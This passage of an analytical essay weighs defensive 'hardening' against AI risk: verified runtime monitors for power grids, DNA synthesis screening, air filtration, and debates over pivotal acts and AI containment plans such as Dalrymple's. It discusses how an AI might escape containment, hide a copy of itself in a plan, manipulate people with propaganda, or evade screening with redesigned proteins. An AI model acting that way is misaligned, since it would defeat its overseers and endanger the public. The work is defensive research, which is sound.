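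Suppose the AI tries to deal with the 1.4 GW loss cheaply, by asking factories and car chargers to use less power, with the battery rule as its backup. Once the batteries take over, they let the frequency fall by another 0.25 Hz before they stop it. At this rate of fall, the grid is therefore recoverable as long as the frequency is at least 49.75 Hz. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds and the AI's measures have no effect, events unfold like this:

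- **0.6 seconds after the loss:** The frequency is 49.85 Hz. Two more steps would take it to 49.75, which is still recoverable, so the AI continues.
- **0.8 seconds:** The frequency is 49.80 Hz. Two more steps would take it to 49.70, which is too low, so the monitor schedules the handover.
- **1.0 second:** The batteries take over at 49.75 Hz.
- **2.5 seconds:** The fall stops at 49.5 Hz.

The monitor checks no more than 0.4 seconds ahead, which is far easier than proving how an AI will behave for a year. Ammann uses the design to answer critics who say guarantees about physical systems can cover only short periods. She has a good case, since a chain of short guarantees can protect the grid for as long as the backup works.

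She also cites a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that a verifier approve an AI for a limited time, after which the AI would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. Operators can't shut down a national grid the way they can an AI, so the safe mode would have to be able to run the grid without the AI for weeks.

Simplex does not help with an attack that the backup could not have survived alone. In the example, the backup cannot recover the grid after a loss of 2.8 GW, even if it takes over immediately. The relays that cut off customers in 2019 could act as a cruder second backup, but they would cause a partial blackout.

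An attacker may also disable the backup. In December 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They corrupted equipment at substations so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. The hackers could not disable manual switching because it did not depend on the network they had entered.

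### Trials on real and simulated grids

Ammann considers electricity grids a good fit for guaranteed safe AI because scientists understand them well and chaotic effects do not dominate. She thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what particular people decide to do. Grids mostly avoid this difficulty because, although nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle, the combined demand of millions of households is fairly steady.

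Recent projects have tested AI on parts of the problem. SAGEflex, one of the two Oxford projects that ARIA funds, is studying safeguards for AI agents that coordinate small devices such as electric cars and home batteries. AI4REALNET, a European project that runs until 2027, is developing AI assistants for the people who operate electricity, rail and air traffic networks. On a simulated grid, the assistant recommends ways to relieve an overloaded line, and a human operator decides. In a May 2025 field trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours of high demand.

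The Phoenix trial used real equipment, but it saved well under a megawatt, and the evidence that the software worked was a measurement rather than a proof. None of the three projects has put a proof-checked AI in charge of a live national grid. ARIA's decision in 2026 to drop its second round of funding for physical systems has probably made a demonstration on that scale less likely in the next few years.

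In early 2025, in the discussion of Ammann's replies, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", a term for products that companies announce but never deliver. He also said he would love to see a demonstration project. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the paper that defined the approach, thought the charge unfair because the paper was less than a year old. He pointed to projects that ARIA and others were funding as future tests. Since then, there have been impressive demonstrations of verified software, but not yet a comparable one on the physical side of the programme.

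### Dickson's objections and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, argued in 2024 that its supporters underestimate the difference between proofs about programs and proofs about the world. His main example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check its design, but the guarantee did not cover the landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the computer fail. He applies the same argument to DNA synthesis machines. A grid is an easier case for his opponents, though, because its physics is simpler than a living body's.

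Dickson objects that any guarantee will apply only to a "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" representation of the world. Ammann agrees that no model is perfect but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. She adds that engineers can leave out most of the detail, and cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but the researchers modeled it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people.

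The battery theorem supports Ammann, since it needs only a lower limit on *E* and an upper limit on the loss. The table-tennis robot is weaker support because, as she acknowledges, nobody had certified how far the springs could differ from real rubber. A robot can win at table tennis with a model that usually works, but a sound overapproximation must hold even when an opponent is looking for cases where it fails. People also have to establish by experiment that a model is sound, because soundness is a claim about the world. A model can be right about everything it describes and still omit something important, as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal shows.

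Making a model more cautious can also make it useless. Suppose an operator knows only that supply and demand are each between 39 and 41 GW. If the model treats the two as unrelated, it has to allow for a shortfall of 2 GW at any moment, even though supply tracks demand closely in practice. With 140 GW·s of stored energy, the frequency could then pass the limit in 1.4 seconds even on a quiet afternoon, and the verifier would reject almost any plan. A better model would keep track of the link between supply and demand, but a whole grid has a great many such links. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that sound models can be precise enough to be useful "risible". That is too sweeping, since the battery model is useful, but nobody has refuted this view for a grid that includes voltages, markets and millions of customers' devices.

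Dickson next objects that a verifier needs detailed and complete data about a system's present state to predict what it will do, and that nobody can collect such data for most serious threats. Ammann replies that only an exact prediction needs complete data. A proof can cover every starting state within some range, and a runtime monitor can switch to the backup if events depart from the model.

Ammann has the stronger argument on frequency control. Operators already measure frequency many times a second, so they would see almost at once if a loss larger than the model allows made it fall faster. But noticing a problem helps only if there is time to act and a backup strong enough to fix it. An attacker who can falsify the measurements could also hide the faster fall from the monitor. Frequency measurements also cannot reveal whether someone has already planted malicious software in the grid's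 car chargers, which is part of a modern grid's initial state.

Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless" if people really had a guarantee. The word "guarantee" invites this complaint, but the proof only establishes that the frequency will stay in range if the assumptions hold, and the monitor checks for signs that they no longer do. Dougherty therefore describes formal verification as one layer of defence among several, although he reports that Omohundro would rather close the gap between the specification and the world.

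Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a real machine matches the one in the proof. Its circuits might differ from the design, or someone might have added a backdoor. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has changed the system since. She mentions flexHEG, a proposal for secure hardware that could enforce and report on rules for AI chips. She accepts that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware itself.

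This reply answers about half of the objection. A secure chip can confirm which program it is running, but not that the batteries attached to it still work as the proof assumes. Suppose the batteries have aged and can deliver only 1.1 GW. After a loss of 1.4 GW, 0.3 GW would still be missing when they reached full output, and the frequency would fall below 49.5 Hz within six seconds, even though the program was authentic and the proof was valid. Finding the fault would require physical inspection and testing, which are routine for a utility that owns its equipment. Dickson's objection is stronger when the parties distrust each other, as rival governments do, because each would have to let the other inspect its machines.

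All three disputes depend on how much AI can help. Dickson expected AI to be good at finding proofs but saw little sign that it would soon solve the harder problems of modelling and specification. He argued that if solving them required a superintelligence, the solutions would come too late. Ammann expected AI to soon help by suggesting parts of a model for people to check.

The results of 2026 confirmed what both expected about proofs, but they are less informative about models of physical systems. The researchers who verified the xv6 kernel could recognise the error in their processor model because the processor has a written standard. A grid operator has to check a model against the grid itself, and some of the most important measurements come only from rare emergencies.

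### The unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds offered a bet on a much smaller physical system, the provably unpickable lock from *Provably Safe AI*, and called the project a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Goldhaber accepted in late 2024, staking $1,000 against $10,000.

They agreed on these terms:

- **By the end of 2026:** Someone must have produced a formally verified design, with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, and made at least three consistent copies. Otherwise Hatfield-Dodds wins.
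- **By the end of 2027:** If experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed, Goldhaber wins. If one succeeds, Hatfield-Dodds wins.
- **Design:** The lock must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick it must be able to study the design in advance.
- **Unclear outcomes:** If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half of his stake to charity. A member of the team that runs LessWrong acts as arbiter.

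Goldhaber asked why one lock would not be enough. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock someone can make only once is not practical, and that a picker might damage the only copy a few hours into a contest.

The participants also struggled to define "picking". One asked whether it would include using a purpose-built device that opened the lock without breaking it. The requirement for a thousand keys raises a similar problem. Someone trying one key every ten seconds could get through all thousand in less than three hours and open a lock that was otherwise perfect. The specification would have to exclude this method or require many more keys.

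By April 2025, Goldhaber had lowered his estimate of his chances of winning the bet to below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might achieve. At odds of ten to one, he needed a one in eleven chance of winning, or about 9 per cent, to break even, so he no longer had much reason to expect a profit.

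The closest thing to a test in 2026 was an attack on a lock whose design had not been proven secure. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock that moves the key inside the mechanism before testing it, which makes the pins hard for a picker to reach. A lock-picker inserted a blank brass key and gently forced it to turn, which left marks where the pins pressed against the metal. He filed the marked places and tried again, and after more than an hour the lock opened. The designer had added a plastic pin to prevent this kind of attack, but it gave the picker little trouble.

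A reader commenting below the article proposed a lock design that might be easier to prove secure. The key would set some intermediate pins, which would move away from the keyhole before the lock tested them. If nothing the picker can touch depends on the correct combination, the picker learns only whether the lock opened. This follows Omohundro's general advice to design systems so that people can prove things about them, rather than trying to prove things about existing systems. Another commenter doubted that any mechanism could hide all its internal differences from someone with sensitive enough instruments.

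The first deadline is less than four weeks away and nobody appears to have made a formally verified lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will probably win. His victory would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, because he also wins if nobody tries to make one. It would be stronger evidence that little work has gone into proofs about physical devices, even handheld ones.

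## Can biosecurity be hardened in the same way?

The human body is harder to understand than a power grid or a lock because people didn't design it, and biologists often cannot predict what an unfamiliar stretch of DNA would do in it. Biosecurity is still hard to leave out of a hardening plan, because Yudkowsky's usual example of how an AI could kill everyone begins with the AI emailing DNA sequences. In MIRI's edition of his essay, he recalls an old objection to the example, that even a superintelligence might be unable to work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He says he has heard it less since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became able to predict protein shapes.

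In the example, defenders could act when the molecules are ordered. However clever the design, some company has to make them, and it can examine the order first. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, describes a comparison of more than 200 places to interrupt a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Synthetic DNA looked the most promising, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic requires it and an order shows what the customer wants and who the customer is.

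Checking the customer's identity might be more useful against the AI Yudkowsky describes than checking the sequence ordered. Parts for a nanotechnology factory may not resemble any known pathogen, but somebody still has to receive them. Screening is better suited to a more immediate threat, a malicious person using AI as a tutor. In a trial with 153 novices, AI models from mid-2025 gave little help with the full set of laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, although the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then.

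### How DNA screening works

Screening software compares each DNA order with sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA.

SecureDNA, a free system built by biologists and cryptographers, automates most of this. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain that it cuts the genomes of controlled organisms into short overlapping pieces. If β is the set of these pieces, β′ a set of variants that would probably still work, and α the set of pieces that also occur in harmless organisms, the list that triggers an alarm is

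*L* = (β ∪ β′) ∖ α.

Dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with harmless ones, so the system would raise constant false alarms if α were not removed. The system cuts up each new order in the same way and looks for exact matches with *L*.

Customers may regard their orders as trade secrets, and a public copy of *L* could help someone trying to cause harm. SecureDNA therefore compares scrambled versions of the order and *L*. The scrambling needs a secret key, which the operators split among five servers. Any three can do the scrambling together, but none has access to the order or the whole key. The database receives very little information beyond whether there is a match, and the supplier gets a signed receipt for the check. A scientist with permission to study a controlled pathogen can get an order through by attaching a digital token approved by a biosafety officer.

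### What a proof could cover

Two statements about an order *s* would together make a screened order safe:

1. If the software approves *s*, no piece of *s* is in *L*.
2. If no piece of *s* is in *L*, then *s* is harmless.

Statement 1 is about a program and a list, so engineers could prove it with the methods used to verify seL4. They can also prove that the system keeps orders and the list private, on the usual assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. SecureDNA has such proofs for its abstract cryptography, but *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) reports that the first formal analysis of its working protocols found a flaw. Proofs could also cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. Secure hardware inside the machine would block any job that lacked a signed approval, much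 as Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

Statement 2 is about biology, and it is false in general because *L* contains only recognised hazards. The supplier could instead refuse all DNA nobody has seen before, but Baum and colleagues point out that this would ban a wide range of legitimate research, since scientists routinely order sequences not found in nature.

### How well screening performs

Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, report a blind test that NIST, the American standards agency, ran on six screening tools. About half of the 999 DNA fragments came from controlled bacteria and viruses, and the rest came from harmless ones. Every tool caught at least 95 per cent of the fragments of concern and classified at least 97 per cent of all fragments correctly, and a majority vote of the tools would have been right every time. Many of the disagreements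 were about definitions, such as whether a gene that bacteria need for ordinary metabolism should count as dangerous when it comes from a dangerous species.

NIST chose clear cases from organisms on official lists, so the scores are weak evidence about how screening handles new designs. A later study in *Science* found that AI tools could redesign listed proteins in ways that screening software missed. Developers have since patched the software. IFP adds that when researchers redesigned a few harmless proteins in a similar way, the results did not reliably keep their function. Baum and colleagues still expect better protein design to weaken screening gradually. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has shown that it can watermark AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function, which could help suppliers recognise them, but only when the design tool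 adds a watermark.

SecureDNA's developers also tested the system on more than 150,000 real orders from the United States, Europe and China, totalling 67 million nucleotides, the units of DNA. It would have refused 0.27 per cent of the orders without a token. Thirty refusals, or about one per 5,000 orders, were false alarms, all caused by virus strains or mutants missing from the public database GenBank. Known sequences caused no false alarms, which is to be expected because the system removes known harmless pieces from *L* in advance.

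Small differences in the false-alarm rate matter because genuine matches are rare. The tools in NIST's test wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the harmless fragments on average. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders, of which 25 contain controlled sequences. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, its staff would have to investigate about 100 harmless orders as well as the 25, compared with two harmless orders at SecureDNA's measured rate. The comparison is rough, since NIST's fragments were not typical orders and SecureDNA was one of the six tools tested. Laird and colleagues warn that false alarms cost money and tire reviewers, who may then miss a real threat.

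### Coverage and the new American policy

Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily screen about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis. IFP's target for 2030 is also 80 per cent, but it is a share of companies rather than of synthesis. IFP counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, while the consortium has 34 members. So most of the DNA may come from firms that screen, even though most firms are outside the consortium.

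IFP argues that voluntary screening has not gone far enough. In its model of an attacker looking for a supplier, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly once more than half of companies screen. IFP compares this with hidden radio trackers in American cars. Fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, yet thefts fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars had them. The analogy suggests that incomplete screening can deter people, though somebody planning a pandemic may accept more risk than a car thief.

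Cost is a weak excuse for not screening sequences. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes free software from SecureDNA and from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. Checking customers is more expensive, but IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer without reducing accuracy. By comparison, a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210.

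On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new screening policy. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

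NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the system as workable. NIST will test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. However, the requirements will not take full effect until October 2027, and they do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter calling for such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the letter, as did leaders of DNA companies.

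*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, relays three American researchers' comments to *Science* about the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's developers, hoped suppliers would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones, so biosecurity has a problem similar to that of old computers that nobody updates.

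Other governments are moving in the same direction. IFP reported in June that the European Union had included screening in its planned Biotech Act, Britain had made mandatory screening a priority and New Zealand had introduced legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. For example, IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This incentive makes screening easier to spread than a worldwide halt to AI development, which would require companies to give up their main product.

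### Could anyone prove that a sequence is harmless?

Dickson wrote that nobody should expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because a sequence can do harm in many different ways and biology is too complex to model. He argued that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the entire body, which has about 36 trillion cells, for years. He contrasted this with a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

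Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that, to rule out infection, it would be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. A computer could model how each protein in the virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If no pair allowed entry, the virus would pass the check. The check would be a sound overapproximation if it never missed a possible way in.

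She is right that this is a far smaller problem than simulating a body. Human cells have roughly 3,000 kinds of surface protein, so a virus with ten proteins gives about 30,000 pairs. But the check would have to be extremely accurate to be useful. If it wrongly reported possible entry for 1 per cent of harmless pairs, a harmless virus would trigger about 300 false reports, and practically none would pass. For 90 per cent of harmless viruses to pass, the error rate would have to be below about 3.5 per million pairs, assuming the errors were independent. A single missed interaction could also let a dangerous virus through. Programs such as AlphaFold make good predictions about proteins, but there are no proven limits on their errors.

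The check also leaves out some of the harms Dickson had in mind. A toxin can poison people without infecting them, and a plant disease can destroy crops without entering a human cell. Each would need its own specification and model. So Dickson is right about a general proof of harmlessness, but Ammann has shown how someone might one day prove a narrower but still valuable claim.

Even a perfect check would reject useful medicine. Many gene therapies use modified viruses to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so entering human cells is their purpose. Ammann accepts that her check would rule out some of them, and that looking only at what binds to human cells would also flag many drugs. She therefore makes it the first stage of what she calls a "civilisational immune system":

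- **Prediction:** Computers flag every DNA fragment that might help something enter human cells.
- **Preparation:** For each flagged fragment, researchers find an antibody that neutralises the protein it codes for. They store the designs in a database, and clinics have the means to make the antibodies where patients need them.
- **Refusal:** Suppliers do not make fragments for which nobody can find an antibody.
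- **Monitoring:** Large-scale sequencing of samples from the environment looks for any of the flagged threats.

Under this plan, a company could still order DNA for a gene therapy as long as a suitable antibody existed. The plan is less restrictive than a ban on everything that fails the check, because it allows some dangerous things to be made and provides for a remedy.

The antibodies are the least certain part. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators authorised several against the virus, but they stopped working against new variants, and by the end of January 2023 none was still authorised. Stored antibodies might fail in the same way if a virus changed. Doctors would also have to treat people quickly, possibly millions of them. Ammann says the whole system is too hard for current capabilities and offers it partly as an illustration. Nobody has demonstrated the complete system,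 and her case for working on it depends on how much AI might speed up biology.

### Defences that work on unknown pathogens

Some protections don't require anyone to identify the pathogen or prove anything about it. A filter traps a particle because of its size and the way it moves, whether it carries influenza or something new. Buterin includes air filtration among the defensive technologies he wants to speed up. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), treats prevention as one part of a strategy that also includes detection, attribution, response and resilience.

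If a room receives *a* changes of clean air per hour and an infected person releases germs at a steady rate, the concentration of germs in the air settles at a level proportional to 1/*a*. Adding filters or lamps equivalent to another *b* air changes per hour reduces that level to *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its original value.

HEPA filters remove at least 99.97 per cent of particles of the hardest size to catch. In a COVID-19 ward at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, researchers found the virus in the air on all five days before they switched on units combining HEPA filters with ultraviolet light. They found it on none of the five days while the units ran, and on four of the five days after switching them off. Hospitals and airliners have used HEPA filters for decades, but most offices and schools don't have them. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a voluntary standard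 for clean air in buildings during outbreaks.

Far-ultraviolet lamps kill germs with light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates living skin or eyes. Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested them in 2022 in a room-sized chamber with three air changes per hour. The lamps had the same effect as adding 184 air changes per hour, cutting airborne bacteria to 1.6 per cent of the level with ventilation alone. In 2024 researchers at Columbia University reported a 99.8 per cent reduction in infectious airborne virus in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages. Few buildings have these lamps so far, and researchers are still studying the effects of long exposure and of the ozone they produce.

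Removing a given share of pathogens from the air does not reduce infections by the same share. An Australian trial tested germicidal ultraviolet units, not specifically far-ultraviolet ones, in shared areas of four homes for older people. Treated areas had about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections, but this difference could have been due to chance. A second analysis of weekly figures found a clearer reduction of about 12 per cent. Residents could still infect one another at close range or in untreated rooms.

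The same limit applies to a whole country. Suppose each infected person infects three others, half of them at home and half in public buildings. If air treatment prevented 98 per cent of the infections in public buildings, each person would still infect 1.53 others, and the epidemic would keep growing, though more slowly. It would shrink only if households also prevented more than about 35 per cent of the infections at home.

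Monitoring wastewater can give people time to respond to infections, though it does not stop them. In San Diego, researchers detected new COVID-19 variants in sewage up to 14 days before clinical testing did. If cases double every three and a half days, officials who respond two weeks earlier have a sixteenth as many cases to deal with. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered extra vaccinations to children before anyone in the country was reported paralysed.

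Both programmes were looking for known viruses. To find an unknown one, laboratories have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, most of which comes from harmless bacteria. If one fragment in ten million came from a new virus, a laboratory would need to read a billion fragments to find about 100 from that virus. Projects such as the Nucleic Acid Observatory in the United States do this at a limited number of sites. National networks still mostly test for a list of familiar pathogens.

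After a warning, people need protection that is ready to use. A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles, but its effect on an epidemic depends on how many people wear one and how consistently. In a trial of about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, a campaign using cloth and surgical masks raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent and cut confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by about 9 per cent. Respirators should do better when people wear them properly. The larger problem in 2020 was supply. American officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of that. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would be easier to stockpile, and they would work even against an airborne pathogen that was not on any screening list. Buying one for each of 50 million essential workers, at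 $30 apiece, would cost $1.5 billion.

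## Is hardening itself a pivotal act, and is it weak?

Governments can stockpile respirators, DNA companies can screen orders, and utilities can install verified firewalls without waiting for one another. Since Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, people have argued over whether separate efforts like these could substitute for a pivotal act.

### Critch's immune system and Yudkowsky's questions

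In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch described an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become "way more secure", and a network of emitters would use electromagnetic pulses, which destroy electronics, to disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build and install part of the system, which would make it a pivotal process rather than a pivotal act.

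Critch preferred the process mainly because of how people would react to the plan. A laboratory known to be planning to burn its rivals' chips would frighten those rivals into trying to act first. It would also have to recruit people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive could reasonably fear that one of them might leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive. Many states making smaller changes would cause less alarm. Critch set aside whether the immune system would be enough to make humanity safe, and said that it needed many more details.

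Yudkowsky asked whether "way more secure" meant that AGIs with superhuman skill at security had rewritten everything to be formally unhackable, even by hardware attacks such as Rowhammer. He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He suspected that the plan required a world dictatorship, and asked how anyone could be sure it would stay friendly to its citizens.

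An engineer in the discussion answered that a Rowhammer attacker has to know exactly which hardware and software the target uses, and must get the target to run the attacker's code, sometimes for days. A satellite that runs only code stored in read-only memory gives the attacker no way to do this, and three separate computers that vote on every result would outvote one with a flipped bit. The engineer knew of no Rowhammer attack outside research in the eight years since Rowhammer was discovered. Engineers can therefore build some extremely secure machines without superhuman AI. But phones, web browsers and cloud servers are built to run other people's code, so the same methods would not secure most of the internet.

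The emitters are harder to justify. The engineer thought a practical one would need an explosive charge, which would make the plan equivalent to firing missiles at suspicious computers, some of them in Russia or China. A detector monitoring ten billion devices would trigger 10,000 needless attacks a day even if it wrongly flagged only one device in a million each day.

The engineer sketched a detector that would be difficult to hack. The computers that read internet traffic could send only alerts in a fixed format to a supervising machine, which would have no other connection to the outside. They would also signal 100 times a second that they were still working. But even without being hacked, the detector could fail to recognise a rogue AI. Another commenter pointed out that a detector nobody updates would have to recognise AIs that did not exist when its designers built it, while updates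 would give attackers a way in.

Critch showed that a change as large as a pivotal act need not come from a single actor, and gave good reasons to hope it would not, but he did not show that any multi-actor process would be enough. Yudkowsky raised a serious objection to the emitters by showing that dividing coercion among many states does not remove it. He did not show that securing the internet requires either coercion or superhuman AI.

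Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, welcomed discussion of pivotal processes but estimated that, if the future is saved, there is only about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that such a process saves it. He worried that extra steps and actors would cause delays and make a plan's flaws harder to see. He also distinguished a policy that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. For example, American regulators restricted testing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but let the virus do more harm.

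MIRI itself now hopes for a process run by states. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would leave current, safe uses of AI in place, and its terms on inspection and enforcement address the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch. Finding a large cluster of chips is also much easier than recognising a rogue AI from its behaviour.

### Reducing the risk in many steps

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, rejected the search for a pivotal act as "misguided". He argued that aligned AI could shorten the dangerous period through contributions that need not be pivotal: advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

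"Free energy" here means opportunities that nobody has taken, such as profitable trades or useful inventions. If aligned AIs take them first, a rogue AI that arrives later has fewer left to exploit. Poorly defended computers are another opportunity. *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk*, a forum question from the same year, argued that hacking is one of the main ways a new AGI would gain power, and that people can prevent it because every vulnerability is somebody's mistake. Hardening removes this opportunity without requiring an aligned AI to take it first.

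Ordinary contributions could together make survival much more likely. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year and the dangerous period lasts ten years. The chance of surviving it is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Halving the yearly risk raises this to about 60 per cent, and halving the length of the period does almost as much. Doing both raises it to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Each halving could be the combined result of dozens of projects, none of which Yudkowsky would call pivotal.

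But if the yearly risk stays at 5 per cent and the period never ends, the chance of surviving 50 years is only about 8 per cent. Either something has to end the period, or the risk has to keep falling. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved every year, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Hardening could in principle keep lowering the risk without any pivotal act, but defences would have to keep improving faster than the AIs attacking them.

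Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky largely because he expects AI to improve gradually. He thinks that before any AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would have either transformed research or killed people in more mundane ways. Events since 2022 fit this expectation, since AIs can now find and repair serious software flaws but cannot yet destroy the world. This does not show that future progress will also be gradual.

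He also argues that a laboratory with enough power to shut down everyone else's computers could dictate anything else it liked, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks that preferring that route to ordinary political influence would require Yudkowsky to be extremely confident about how governments behave.

However, Christiano does not offer a weak pivotal act. His plan uses aligned AIs, some of them very capable. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have little chance of staying in control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. He denies that survival depends on one decisive act, but he does not dispute that someone has to solve alignment.

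### What the supporters of hardening concede

In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), David Dalrymple listed 13 problems and explained how his plan, which later became *Safeguarded AI*, might solve them. One entry, which links to Critch's post, is "Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities". His answer begins, "Indeed, dangerous capabilities will be required." Dalrymple's plan is one of the most ambitious for verified AI, and he accepted that the AI behind it would not be weak.

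Dalrymple proposes containing the AI's power instead of reducing it. Before training a model large enough to cause a serious accident, developers would formally verify the computing environment it would run in. He cites HACMS as evidence that software can isolate an AI securely, though he expects the engineering to take a lot of work. The AI would stay inside this environment and output only plans for limited tasks, each with a proof that the plan met a safety specification. The plans would have to be too simple for the AI to hide a copy of itself in one. Guards would control access to the building, and the machines would erase their contents if anyone broke in. Any deployed system would also run on a timer, so that people could regularly change course.

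In this plan, verified software must contain a dangerous AI before it can help keep attackers out. The plan is not passively safe, because its safety depends on the containment, the checker and the specification all continuing to work.

One commenter asked how the specification could rule out an AI that made people effectively insane through clever propaganda, since telling good arguments from bad ones may require a full theory of human values. Dalrymple replied that the world model should treat human behaviour as largely unknown, so that the AI could not find a plan that relied on manipulating people. He admitted that somebody could misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how people respond to language.

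Containment also doesn't stop developers from building an AI without it. To address this, Dalrymple wanted limits on computing power almost everywhere, enforced through monitoring. Governments would negotiate the goals of the pivotal process without forming a single world government. His plan would therefore need much of the international cooperation that MIRI's halt needs.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, describes how demanding this would be. AIs close to human level would help build a detailed model of the world, and the leading laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year while the work went on. The plan might quickly fail if someone built AGI sooner than expected or the laboratories could not agree. The people involved would also choose which pivotal process to carry out. The examples given are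 nanobots everywhere or "a very persuasive chatbot". An AI that could do either would be far from passively safe.

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple expected that if one of his assumptions was wrong, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is reasonable if the AI cannot find a proof, because then nobody uses its plan. It is less reassuring if the AI finds a valid proof about a faulty world model, or escapes before it has produced a plan.

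Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) makes the smaller claim that securing infrastructure would reduce the havoc that rogue people or AIs could cause, and so help with "enabling pivotal processes". She limits the approach to AIs that could help someone cause large-scale harm but could not discover and exploit new laws of physics by computation alone. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* (2026) similarly presents success as a large improvement in society's resilience, not as an end to the acute risk period.

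The smaller claim is easier to defend, and much of the evidence from software supports it. But it no longer addresses Yudkowsky's argument, which is about AIs more capable than the ones Ammann has in mind.

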